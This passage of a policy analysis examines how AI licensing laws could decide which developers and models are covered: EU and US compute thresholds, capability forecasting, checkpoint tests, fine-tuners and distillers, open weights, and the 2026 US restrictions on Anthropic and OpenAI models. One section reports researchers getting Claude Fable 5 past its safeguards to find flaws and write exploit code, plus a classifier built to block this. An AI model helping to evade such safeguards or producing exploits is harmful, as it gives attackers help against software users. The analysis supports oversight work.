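The EU's AI Act can cover a developer before its model is tested because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the threshold is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

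In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. A developer whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must report the figure and how it calculated it. A developer below the threshold must keep checking in case the run grows. Firm C knows its compute budget when it approves the plan, so its notice is due 46 days before training starts.

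The developer can contest the presumption in the same notice. It must show that its model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models, and it can submit forecasts as well as test results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The further the model is above the threshold, the harder the case is to make. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

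The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A licensing law could sensibly do the same, since a developer would then gain nothing by drawing out its arguments. But it would have to change what the developer must disprove, because the European definition could keep Firm A covered for abilities that are not dangerous.

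A license also creates a delay that the European notice does not. Firm C can notify the Commission and start training on schedule, but under a licensing law it would have to wait for an answer. If the authority took 100 days and Firm C applied when it approved its plan, the chips would sit idle for 40 days. At the prices assumed earlier for Firm B, the idle chips would cost about $5 million a day, or $200 million in total. A provisional license, which takes effect automatically unless the authority objects by a deadline, would avoid most of this cost.

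The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act, appears to have left Article 52 unchanged. Since 2 August, however, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

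The Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service the company sells. A developer that trained a model purely for its own research could probably stay outside the rules, however much compute it used.

### Covering a run that has already started

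California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same words. If the laws covered only developers that had "trained" such a model, Firm C could argue that it was exempt until its training run ended.

The wording still leaves some doubt about when coverage begins. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On day 10, Firm C has used a quarter of that amount. The natural reading is that the bill already covers the firm, because it has started to train what will become a frontier model. But its lawyers could argue that no frontier model exists before day 40, and if the run failed on day 35, there would never be one. Legislators could remove the doubt by referring to a run that the developer *expects*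 to exceed the threshold.

Early coverage achieves little if the duties come later. In California, an ordinary frontier developer has to report serious incidents, but its transparency report is due only when it deploys a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer has 90 days to publish its safety framework (or longer in the Act's first year). If Firm C met the revenue and spending tests and qualified on day 1, its framework would be due on day 91, a month before the end of the main run. If it qualified on day 40, the framework would be due on day 130, after the run.

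A licensing law can't simply copy this clause, because a developer that needs a license only once it *has initiated* training has already started the activity that the license is meant to control. The law would have to forbid *beginning* such a run without a license. A capability-based version would forbid beginning, without a license, a run that the developer expects to produce a model above the capability threshold, so somebody would have to forecast what the model will be able to do.

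### Can anyone forecast an ability?

Developers are good at forecasting a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a developer can train several small models and extend the curve. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that particular abilities are harder to forecast because sudden jumps during training can break such extrapolation.

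Some early attempts to predict models' abilities were encouraging. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using smaller models, some trained with only a thousandth of the compute, to predict GPT-4's success on a set of short programming problems. It also warned that certain abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues introduced "observational" scaling laws, which use publicly released models instead of new training runs. Using about 100 such models, they found that a few underlying factors explained most benchmark scores, and that simple tests could predict how well a model would do as an agent.

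The strongest recent case for forecasting comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose the formula

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of questions a model gets right, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit separately for each benchmark. They fitted it to small models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points.

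Suppose Firm C trains two trial models on its planned data. One uses 10^24 FLOP and scores 20% on a hazardous biology test, and the other uses 10^25 FLOP and scores 40%. The formula predicts a score of about 67% for the full run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the law requires a license for models that score 50% or more, Firm C should expect to need one, and it can find this out using less than 4% of the compute of the full run.

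But Firm C is extrapolating over a factor of 30, well beyond the 6.7 that Krajewski and colleagues tested, and the largest models in their study used less than a thousandth of the American threshold. They also left out small models that scored within five points of random guessing, because those scores were too noisy. Their results therefore tell us little about forecasting abilities that no small model has yet, which are the ones a licensing authority would most like to forecast.

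Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, as models got larger, performance worsened, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved abruptly. Small changes in method also affected the results. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

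The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with a consistent recipe and used popular benchmarks on which small models already had some success. A developer that controls its own recipe can therefore forecast some scores well, but an authority comparing results from different companies should expect less accurate forecasts.

Even a developer has to work hard to make a reliable forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that very small models follow scaling laws only if researchers tune their training settings thoroughly. They could not estimate a law reliably after trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. An authority that received a developer's forecast would need to know how many combinations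 of settings the developer had tried.

Industry-wide forecasts instead estimate how well a good developer could do with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, the estimate remained accurate for models released over the next few months, but in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it. An authority could set a compute presumption by using such estimates to find how much compute the best developers need to reach the pass mark. The study checked its predictions only within the compute range of earlier models, so it is weak evidence about a run larger than any before.

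None of these forecasts concerns a weapon or a real cyberattack. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting uplift from several public benchmarks, each weighted using earlier trials with people. Developers would then not have to run a trial of several months for every model, but researchers would need results from many trials to estimate the weights, and biology has had only a few large ones. In cybersecurity, two models solved the Zero Energy range earlier than British officials had expected.

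A forecast is therefore more useful for bringing a developer under the rule than for exempting it. If Firm C's small models are good at hazardous biology, a larger one will probably be better, but the ability may still appear in the larger model even if the small ones show no sign of it. The European guidelines let developers use forecasts to argue for an exemption, the purpose for which they are least reliable.

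### Testing a partly trained model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Evaluators can run quick tests on each copy and compare the scores with earlier models' scores. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing more thoroughly if scores jump in a dangerous field, and tightening security for the rest of the run if those tests confirm the concern. Firm C could learn of a problem on about day 33, nearly four months before tests on the finished model would reveal it.

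A checkpoint may score badly because it has not yet had post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that models without post-training already scored close to the best achievable on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A checkpoint test might therefore reveal knowledge of virology fairly well, but would probably understate a model's ability to break into networks, which takes long chains of reasoning and the use of tools. Evaluators could first give a copy of the checkpoint some quick post-training, though this would take extra time and compute.

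Researchers may eventually be able to detect an ability inside a model before it shows up in tests. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined public models as they learned to continue a repeated sequence. An internal component that the skill depends on appeared one published checkpoint before the skill did. One model later lost part of the skill, so a result at one checkpoint may not hold at the next. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the skill was far simpler than planning a cyberattack.

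Checkpoint tests alone don't solve the circularity problem. If no law yet covers Firm C, it has no legal duty to run any tests on day 30. A legislature needs some other basis for requiring them, such as compute or registration.

### Using the developer's last model

A law could require a developer whose last model was above the capability threshold to hold a license before it starts the next one. The next model will probably be above the threshold too, because companies rarely set out to build a less capable successor. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already have a similar effect with compute thresholds. They cover a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so they continue to apply while it plans another.

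This approach misses the first dangerous model that each developer builds. It does not cover Firm C, which has no earlier model of this size. Even an established developer can cross the threshold in a single step, as the 49-point jump between two OpenAI models on Irregular's easy hacking challenges suggests. A law could add a safety margin, but if the pass mark were 60%, a margin large enough for another such jump would cover every developer whose last model scored above 11%, including many that would never build anything dangerous.

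### Registering first

Registration can start earlier than licensing because nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. In 2023, Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a registry with a threshold just above the largest model then available, GPT-4. They chose that threshold because the government knew little about larger models, and they did not claim that danger began there. An authority that knew which developers were training large models could demand checkpoint tests from them and require a license if the results were worrying.

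Hadfield's registry is for developers that want to deploy a model, so Firm C could wait to register until shortly before day 180. To solve this timing problem, a law would have to require registration when the developer approves its plan. The law would also need to impose a few duties immediately, particularly on security, because if Firm C only had to register, it could tell the government everything about its model and still guard it badly for the whole run.

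### Cheap tests before costly ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, uses cheap tests to decide who must take costly ones. A developer can skip the costly tests while all three of these conditions hold:

- Its models score below set marks on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming.
- They score well below human experts and leading models on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
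- It has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

Once any condition fails, the developer must test more thoroughly, for example by giving non-experts safe tasks that resemble weapons work. It repeats these tests at least every six months, and whenever a new model uses four times as much "effective" compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as the last model tested. Before training a leading model further, it must also submit a written case to an outside reviewer for approval, arguing that the next stage will not cross a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards.

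The template is a voluntary company policy, but a licensing law could use the same structure. It would spare most small firms costly tests they could not afford. It could also miss a larger number of dangerous models, because a model that the cheap tests fail to flag never gets the costly ones. If the cheap tests caught 95% of dangerous models and the costly tests caught 80% of those, the authority would find 76% overall. The cheap tests should therefore have a low threshold for sending a model on to the costly ones, even though this would send on more harmless models too.

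METR doesn't specify the threshold scores, but suggests setting them below those of the best models of early 2024. Thresholds that low would no longer screen out many models. One of METR's reference scores is GPT-4o's 85.7% on MMLU, and Phi-4, a small model, scored within a point of that. The thresholds would need regular updates, ideally based on evidence about which scores are associated with dangerous abilities.

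The retests every six months account for improvements in post-training. Another reason to continue testing after release is that people often discover unexpected capabilities only once a system is in use, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes. An authority that cleared a model on day 164 would therefore need the power to reconsider that decision.

### The calendar for Firms B and C

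The table is based on the assumptions that cheap tests take three days, expensive tests take two weeks, and Firm C's finished model is above the capability threshold.

| Solution | First covers Firm C | What it misses about Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption at 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Notice 46 days before the start, full duties from about day 4 | Its adaptation is probably too small to count |
| "Initiated the training" at 10^26 FLOP | Day 1, or day 40 on a narrow reading | Its own run is a hundredth of the threshold |
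| Forecast from smaller runs | Before day 1, if the forecast is above the pass mark | Its ability comes from special data, not scale |
| Monthly checkpoint tests | Day 33 at the earliest | It finishes before the first test |
| Developer's last model | Not during this run | It may have no earlier model |
| Registration at the plan, license after testing | Registration before day 1, license from day 164 | Everything, if the compute threshold is above 10^24 FLOP |
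| Two-stage tests of the finished model | Flagged on day 153, license from day 167 | Nothing, if somebody makes it take the tests |

Firm B starts from an open-weight model that another developer trained and needs 10^24 FLOP of further training. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider under the European rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Firm B would therefore become the provider only if the original model had used less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 1,000 chips, Firm B's 700,000 chip-hours would take about 29 days, so the run would end before the first test if a law required one every 30 days. Requiring tests after a set amount of training would work better.

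Another reason forecasts based on compute would miss Firm B is that it changed its training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but this holds only if the training data stay the same.

METR's condition about chemical and biological data is more promising, because a developer knows what data it plans to use before it starts training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar exception for developers that use compute to screen out small models. A licensing law could presume that a model exceeds the threshold if its developer plans either a very large run or substantial training on hazardous biological data. The law would cover Firm C from the time it made its plan and Firm B from the day it chose its data. Either firm could use later tests to rebut the presumption.

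That presumption would also cover a small firm building a harmless assistant for vaccine researchers. The firm would need quick access to a provisional license and a cheap way to show its model was safe. The authority would also have to find out that firms of this size were training on such data, since they use too little compute to attract attention.

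## Which developer is covered when a model crosses the threshold?

Suppose the authority has tested Firm B's adapted model and found it to be above the threshold. At least three organizations are involved with the model. Another developer released the original weights, Firm B trained them further on biological data, and a cloud company runs the adapted model for Firm B's customers. A licensing law needs a rule of attribution to determine which of them must hold the license.

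Existing laws and proposals define the developer differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name as the provider, so a company that hires a contractor to train its model is the provider. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers an entity that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, which could include both the company and the contractor. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), defines a developer as someone who sets the goals of training and who performs or directs the training or the release. That would probably exclude a contractor who only follows instructions.

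### Training someone else's model further

If a provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. Another firm that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third compute test as a rough guide to when that happens. A spokesperson quoted by The Stack said companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

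A threshold of one-third of the original compute is far too high for dangerous capabilities. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. Because the guidelines aren't binding and the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that Firm B changed the model's systemic risk with a much smaller training run, but Firm B could hardly have predicted this from the guidelines.

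The test also gives a strange result when a firm doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The firm must compare its own run with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model posed systemic risk, and with a third of 10^23 FLOP if it did not. Firm B's 10^24 FLOP is below the higher threshold but thirty times the lower one, so Firm B would become a provider by adapting the weaker model but not by adapting the stronger one. Even as a provider, it would mainly owe documentation and copyright duties, limited to its own modification.

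The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem because it adds later training to the original run but sets no minimum for the later part. A student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations has arguably trained a frontier model. The student would escape the bill's main duties, which start with "large" developers, but a licensing law that borrowed the definition without the size tiers would require the student to get a license.

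Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the modified version. This definition suits a capability trigger best, because the authority can test the model that Firm B made, however little compute the firm used. In his draft, however, Ball prefers tort law, under which victims sue for harm, to licensing, and he requires a safety framework only from developers that spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months.

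Ball's definition would be too broad for licensing whenever the original model was already above the threshold. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model to summarize patients' notes would count as the developer of a dangerous model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) would ideally regulate a modifier only if it is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulating it would meaningfully reduce that risk. Firm B meets the first condition, but the hospital does not. A law could require a license from a modifier that takes a model past the threshold, makes an already dangerous model more capable in the same field, or removes its safeguards.

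### Adding tools or distilling

A firm can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, such as by connecting it to a web browser or having it produce many answers and pick the best. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on these techniques and on fine-tuning. Most of the techniques studied improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. On that measure, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with at least 1.5 × 10^26.

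The Commission's one-third test counts only training compute, so the firm that added the tools would score zero. Under Ball's draft, the firm would be a "deployer" rather than a developer. A deployer is someone who offers an AI system (a model together with its tools) to others. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the change, because it counts as a "substantial modification" any new feature that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that the EU has not clearly defined an AI model, which leaves the status of some modified models in doubt.

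The authority could avoid much of this difficulty by testing every model with the best tools that others are likely to add. The original developer would then need the license from the start, and firms that added ordinary tools would not need one. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that original developers leave a safety margin for likely modifications. Sometimes the margin will be too small. If one firm's unusual tools take a model past the threshold, that firm should need the license, since it controls the dangerous combination. If any customer can do the same by paying for more run-time compute, the authority should reclassify the model and require its developer to hold a license.

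Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that distills a model need not count the compute used to train the original model. It must count the compute used to generate its training data, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. A small firm that distills a covered model will therefore usually stay below 10^25 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act counts earlier training only when a developer modifies an existing model, and a distilled model is arguably a new one.

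A capability trigger handles distillation better because the authority tests the new model directly. But somebody has to notice that the new model exists. The law could presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold is also above it, and let the distiller rebut this with cheap tests. Distilled models are often less capable than the originals, so many distillers should be able to rebut the presumption.

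### Private use, hosting and purchase

The EU's rules probably leave out a model used only for its developer's own research, but they cover internal use that affects people's rights in the EU. The FRONTIER Act is broader. It applies to models "used" in commerce as well as those offered to others, and a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. A requirement to hold a license for developing models would cover Firm B even if only its own 40 staff used the model.

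It is harder to decide whether hosts need a license. When a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the provider. Ball would classify a cloud company that offers the model to customers as a deployer. Requiring a full developer's license from either host would make little sense, because neither chose the training data or can easily judge what the model can do. But a cloud company that stores secret weights could leak them, so the authority could require Firm B to use a secure host as a condition of its license.

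A customer who sends questions to Firm B's model over the internet has no weights to guard and should not need a license. If Firm B installs a copy on the customer's servers, the customer can modify the model or lose it, so the law could let Firm B supply such copies only to other license holders. If a larger company bought Firm B, it would also acquire the weights, so the authority should have to approve the transfer of the license.

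### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows who has them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this spread irreversible. If everyone who holds a copy needed a license, a great many people would break the law, and no authority could find them. According to Williams and colleagues, the Hugging Face repository alone hosted more than 900,000 models in early 2025. Many seem to be modified versions of others.

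The authority has to act before a developer releases a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act names releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, and under Ball's draft, deciding whether to release them is part of what a developer does. The EU exempts open-source providers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The US framework for testing frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models. A licensing law could go further and make publishing weights a separate activity that needs specific permission.

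The authority would then have to decide how far the original developer must anticipate what others do with the weights. Williams and colleagues give 10% of the original training compute as an example of a limit on fine-tuning by outsiders. A law could require the original developer to test what modifications up to that size could achieve. If Firm B's starting model took 10^26 FLOP to train, Firm B used 1% of that, so the original developer should have tested something similar. But if the law also used the Commission's one-third test, nobody would be responsible for modifications that used between 10% and a third of the original compute. It would be safer to let responsibility overlap, with the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications that take little compute, and Firm B responsible for the model it made.

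None of this helps if the original developer is abroad and ignores the law. A national authority could still license Firm B and any other domestic firm that takes the foreign model past the threshold, but it couldn't stop people from downloading the weights.

### How the covered group grows

A fixed capability threshold covers more developers over time because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues point out that the same trend lets each developer build a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders usually discover a new ability first. Companies with moderate budgets can reproduce it later, and eventually individuals can too. In one example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

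Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. If the compute needed also falls threefold a year, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. The last column uses Ho's faster estimate, in which the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

| Training budget | Years until affordable, threefold fall | Years until affordable, tenfold fall |
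|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| $10 million | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| $2 million (Firm B) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| $100,000 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

These figures are for developers who start from nothing. A developer who builds on an open-weight model can skip most of the cost, and such models are only months behind the proprietary frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general capability since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

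The lag in hacking is longer but still short. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag in hazardous biology may be different.

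An authority that first finds a dangerous ability in a leading company's model may therefore have three to seven months before people can download a similar model. If the authority takes 100 days to decide on a license, much of that time will have passed before its first decision.

### Universities and small firms

Critics can fairly object that a rule meant for a few giant companies will also require university laboratories and start-ups to hold licenses. Williams and colleagues expect the costs to fall disproportionately on small developers, causing some to leave the market and others to ignore the rule. Regulators would also need more staff, and there may not be enough experts to assess every developer's safety arguments.

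Exempting small organizations would answer the objection, but it would also exempt Firm B. Tiered requirements are more promising. A university that studies a dangerous model on its own computers needs to keep the weights secure and unpublished, but doesn't need the internal audits and board procedures of a company with millions of users. The authority could give it a short research license with those two conditions and help it meet them.

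Governments can also control other things an attacker needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment, which would hinder a would-be bioterrorist whichever model they used. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities. Hacking has no checkpoint like DNA synthesis, so defense depends more on using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

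These measures become more important as an ability spreads. Licensing can prevent a great deal of harm while only a few developers have a dangerous model, but licensing one more developer after thousands have one adds little if anyone can download a model with the same ability.

### When coverage ends

A model remains a risk after its developer takes it off the market, because a thief can still steal the stored weights. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but the Act's main duties depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months, recalculated each month. A company whose revenue or spending fell far enough would leave the "large" tier while still storing the same weights. The Commission describes a model's life as its development, market availability and use, which leaves the status of a retired model in storage unclear. A licensing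 law should end coverage only after the developer has deleted the weights, including backups, or transferred them to another license holder.

A developer may also stop being covered because the threshold changes. Under the FRONTIER Act, an increase in the threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and does not cancel duties that arose earlier. The EU's relative threshold changes automatically. If the Commission has designated a model individually, however, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and give new and detailed reasons why the model no longer poses systemic risk.

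A threshold's metric may need to change as well as its value, and Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace the metric. The European Commission planned to review its compute threshold in 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

If the threshold is a fixed level of danger, Firm B should not be released from the license requirement just because a rival has built a better model. It should have to show that the danger has fallen, for example because DNA suppliers now reliably block the orders that its model would help someone place. If Firm B instead shows that equally capable weights are available to everyone, the authority could reasonably drop the duty to guard the model against theft, while still requiring Firm B to report incidents and to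 get permission before making the model any better at biology.

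## What happened when the United States began sorting models by cyber capability in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted AI models from Anthropic and then OpenAI because of what the models could do. Congress had passed no licensing law, so officials used an export control in one case and a request in the other. This is the closest any country has come to operating a capability trigger, although most of the public evidence about it comes from the two companies affected.

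### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, treats that announcement as the start of the process that led to a presidential order. Anthropic says it worked with officials on the approach for the ten weeks to the end of June, which puts the start at about 21 April. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting among officials over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be delayed the order for weeks.

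President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of the order concerns defending government networks, but Section 3 deals with new AI models. The order gave several departments until 1 August, 60 days after the signing, to carry out that section.

### What Section 3 says

Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, this phrase seems to refer to setting the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to mean that the director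 both sets the threshold and decides whether each model meets it. Rosen and O'Brien read it the same way in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

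The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, but no minimum. It also sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer's question, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer would have little chance to contest a designation.

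Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But it does not stop the government from using powers it already has, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Wilson Sonsini notes that Section 3(c) does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

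The order sorts models, but a designation doesn't require the developer to do anything, such as guard its other models or vet its staff. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model like Firm B's, which is strong at hazardous biology, would fall below it however dangerous it was. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman wants the government to also consider chemical, biological and nuclear abilities and automated AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to examine models that companies use internally and never plan to release. The order's text doesn't exclude those models, but its 30-day window makes sense only for a model that a company plans to release.

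Cyber ability is probably the easiest place to start. A 30-day window is long enough to run a model against a simulated network many times, but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. A biology version of the order would need a longer window or have to rely on question sets.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

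At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

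Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

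If those results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. But the government has not published its side and may have had a reasonable worry that Anthropic's tests don't address. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials knew that Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and someone had just got past them, if only for a minor task. The two sides disagreed about how well Anthropic had contained the underlying model, though they agreed about what it could do.

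Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Wider access to Mythos 5 was still being negotiated.

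The government acted three days after the release, so a capability trigger can evidently work fast. But export law was a poor fit because it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The order was about foreigners, yet it also cut off every American customer.

The episode could also make companies less candid. If a report of a minor bypass can take a model off the market, a company that finds one in its own or a partner's model has a reason to keep quiet.

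### OpenAI's limited release

In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its release, which Axios describes as a first. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. This threshold is a comparison with a reference model, but officials never said publicly which test they used or how close to Mythos a model had to be.

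OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited release on 26 June. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was below "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for hacking ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. On the ExploitBench test, it did about as well as Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. The government's working threshold was therefore lower than OpenAI's highest one, or was based on something else.

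About 20 partners had access at first, according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but that they couldn't share how the White House was approving customers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration cleared a wide release on 7 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

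Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. OpenAI still objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. Quartz says the model's abilities in biology and coding also drew scrutiny, so in practice the review may have gone beyond the order's cyber threshold.

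Quartz also says that the government-approved customer list went beyond the order. Section 3 does provide for choosing early partners jointly, but as part of a framework that did not yet exist. On 26 June the agencies still had five weeks to finish the benchmarking process and set the threshold. Officials seem to have decided both June cases without them, so neither case tests the order's own trigger.

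### A finished framework that nobody published

The administration met its 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House presented the framework to selected companies on 4 August.

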